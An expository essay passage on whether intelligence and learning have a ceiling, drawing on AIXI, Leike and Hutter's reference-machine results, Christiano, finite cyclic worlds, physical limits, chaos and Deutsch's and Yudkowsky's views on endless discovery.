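No program reaches the maximum score, because AIXI is not computable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that programs can still get arbitrarily close to it if rewards count for less the later they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 100 steps contributes only about 0.6% of the total weight. A program could therefore copy AIXI's first 100 actions from a table, do anything after that, and score within 0.006 of the maximum. The table would need more than 10³⁰ entries even if the agent could observe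 only two different things at each step, and there is no general method for filling it in. Because programs can get arbitrarily close to the maximum but never reach it, every program is outscored by some other program, so there is no best one.

### Who sets the scale?

Kolmogorov complexity can differ between programming languages, or reference machines, by up to a fixed amount. This difference usually matters little, but it can reverse the ranking of agents on Legg and Hutter's scale.

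Leike and Hutter give the example of a world where the agent's first action is to press one of two buttons. One leads to the maximum reward for ever, and the other to no reward for ever. They then choose a language that gives this world 99.9% of the weight. The language can do this by reserving nearly all the short programs for that world, which makes every other world's programs only about ten bits longer. Any agent that presses the rewarding button first scores above 0.999, and any that presses the other scores below 0.001, however clever it is later.

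They prove that for any reference machine, there is another whose AIXI scores almost as badly as possible by the standards of the first. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. Every policy also passes a test that avoids choosing a reference machine, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Every policy passes because, for any rival, one can build a world that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

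These reference machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith. Leike and Hutter treat the results as a guide to what a natural machine should not be like. But researchers have not found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. Until they do, "the most intelligent possible agent" is incomplete unless we also specify a reference machine.

### A society of perfect agents

Hutter (2012) asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* whether intelligence has an upper limit. It clearly does in a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, because people can find the optimal strategy and extra speed can't improve on it. Chess also has an optimal strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computing, so players can keep getting closer to optimal play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a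 perfect chess computer, but probably not for a perfect Go computer.

How close intelligence seems to be to a limit depends on how we measure it. If a perfect chess program scores 1 and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, progress seems to be slowing. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same programs go from 10 to 100 to 1,000, with no apparent limit. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, but notes that a tiny advantage can decide a competition between agents, as a split second can decide a race.

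Hutter thinks competition might also bring development to an endpoint. He imagines a simulated society whose members compete for computing power. Members that want more of it and use it well will spread, and over time all members will come to resemble AIXI as closely as their computing power allows. Development could end in a society of maximally intelligent agents. Hutter calls these predictions speculative.

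The weakest premise is that competition rewards what Legg and Hutter's scale measures. Competition favours whatever succeeds in one actual environment, while the scale averages performance over all computable ones. Hutter mentions that bacteria are very good at surviving and replicating without being intelligent. A society of AIXIs also couldn't rely on AIXI's usual guarantees, and even agents with a reflective oracle would have to keep learning about one another. The argument gives no reason to think that such a society would run out of things to learn.

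### The best use of a fixed amount of computing

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano compared this to asking whether strength has one, and said the answer depends on what is held fixed. There are only finitely many ways to carry out 10⁴⁰ operations, so for any particular idea of "best", one of them is the best. If computing power and program length are unlimited, there is probably no bound.

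There are 2^1,000,000 programs that are a million bits long. If we run each on the same hardware for the same limited time and score it by the same measure, at least one must get the highest score. An agent that ran such a program would be fully optimised for that hardware and that measure. But nobody could find the program by testing them all, and the agent might have no way to prove that no other program scores higher.

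The second half fits Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program if the inputs can be any size. Christiano added that there is an optimal way to behave for an agent with a fixed goal, placed in the universe like a small box with inputs and outputs. Finding it would almost certainly require the agent to simulate every universe it might be in, which is far too slow for any physical machine. So there is a ceiling here too, but only for an agent with unlimited computing power.

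### A finite world repeats itself

Learning can also end without anyone having understood anything. Suppose a world has finitely many possible states, nothing enters it from outside, each state fully determines the next, and time goes on forever in steps. If there are N states, some state must occur twice within the first N + 1 steps. Since the same state always has the same successor, the world then repeats the same sequence of states forever.

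For example, suppose the state is a single digit, and the rule is to double it and keep only the last digit. Starting from 1, the world goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 2, 4, 8, 6 and so on. It never returns to 1, but it repeats 2, 4, 8, 6 for ever.

An agent in such a world is part of the world's state, so its memory repeats too. If the agent discovers something in one cycle, it must forget it before the next, and it will then make the same discovery again, infinitely many times. It can't notice the repetition, because counting the cycles would require a memory that differed in each one, and then the world would not be repeating. The agent might also hold the same false belief throughout every cycle. Its learning is over only in the sense that nothing new will ever happen.

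Suppose the world's laws are reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. Then the loop can't have a lead-in like the 1 in the example, so the world must return to the state in which it began. An agent that started out ignorant will eventually be exactly as ignorant again, so learning can never lead to a permanent final state.

The argument fails if chance is involved, because the same state can then lead to different next states. Even then, a finite agent has only finitely many states, so in an endless world it can keep learning forever only by forgetting, as the weather guesser did when it replaced yesterday's guess with today's.

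### Is our world like that?

Physics supports some of these assumptions better than others. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information, and most physicists accept some limit of this kind. If so, any physical agent has finitely many distinguishable states. But nobody knows whether the universe is finite, and the part that any one agent can reach is not sealed off, since light and matter cross its boundary. The results of quantum measurements also appear to involve chance.

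Even if all the assumptions held, the loop could be too long to matter. A world of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. If it changed state a trillion trillion times a second, it could run for more than 10⁴⁸ times the present age of the universe before repeating.

An agent would probably run out of usable energy long before that. Freeman Dyson calculated in 1979 that a civilisation in an expanding universe could think for ever on a finite supply of energy, by thinking more and more slowly and sleeping in between. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion is speeding up. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman then argued that Dyson's plan fails if this continues, because space never cools below a certain temperature and the civilisation eventually can't get rid of its waste heat, even by sleeping. If they are right, the agent would stop learning only because it could no longer think.

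### Tasks with a low ceiling

An agent may also have little to gain because the task itself allows only modest success. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) distinguish two reasons a machine might be unable to do much better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that no mind bound by the laws of physics could do it well.

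Their main example of a hard task is predicting chaotic systems such as the weather. By their account, simulations predict the weather better than historical averages for about ten days, and worse after that. Better measurements help only a little, because errors grow exponentially. At small enough scales, quantum uncertainty sets a limit that no instrument can remove.

Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence can still be useful in chaotic systems. Somebody who can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year can still predict how often it will rain, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence for this is thin. Single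 neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences in the same way.

Even if the limit on how good an agent can get is low, an agent that reaches it must keep observing. The best possible weather forecaster would still need new measurements every morning.

### Discovery without end

The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can solve any problem that the laws of nature don't make insoluble, given the right knowledge, and that every solution brings new problems. He also denies that there could be an ultimate explanation, because one could always ask why that explanation is the right one. In his view, knowledge can therefore keep growing, and it will always be at an early stage compared with what is still to come.

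Hutter describes a case that seems to count against this. If the inhabitants of a sealed simulation knew the program that ran it, they would already have a theory of everything and would not need to search for one. Deutsch could answer that they would still not know why they had that program and not another. They would also have plenty to work out, since no program can determine what every pattern will eventually do, even in a world as simple as Conway's Game of Life.

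In the 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky considered whether an immortal mind would run out of new challenges. Learning uses them up, because nobody can have the same insight for the first time twice. A mind that generalises well uses them up faster, since it sees many different puzzles as the same puzzle. But a more intelligent mind can grasp ideas that a lesser one can't, and Yudkowsky expects the supply of these to grow much faster than the mind does. People can discover more than chimpanzees can, and the difference is proportionally much larger than the difference in brain size. If so, a mind that kept growing would always have more to learn than it had time for.

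Yudkowsky was asking what would make a long life worth living, so the essay gives no reason to think that each new insight would help an agent make better choices. His answer also requires the mind to keep growing. A mind of fixed size has finitely many states, so it must eventually forget something to learn anything new. Deutsch's unlimited growth of knowledge likewise needs unlimited memory and energy. He has suggested that people might one day draw energy from whatever is driving the expansion of the universe, but nobody yet knows what that is.
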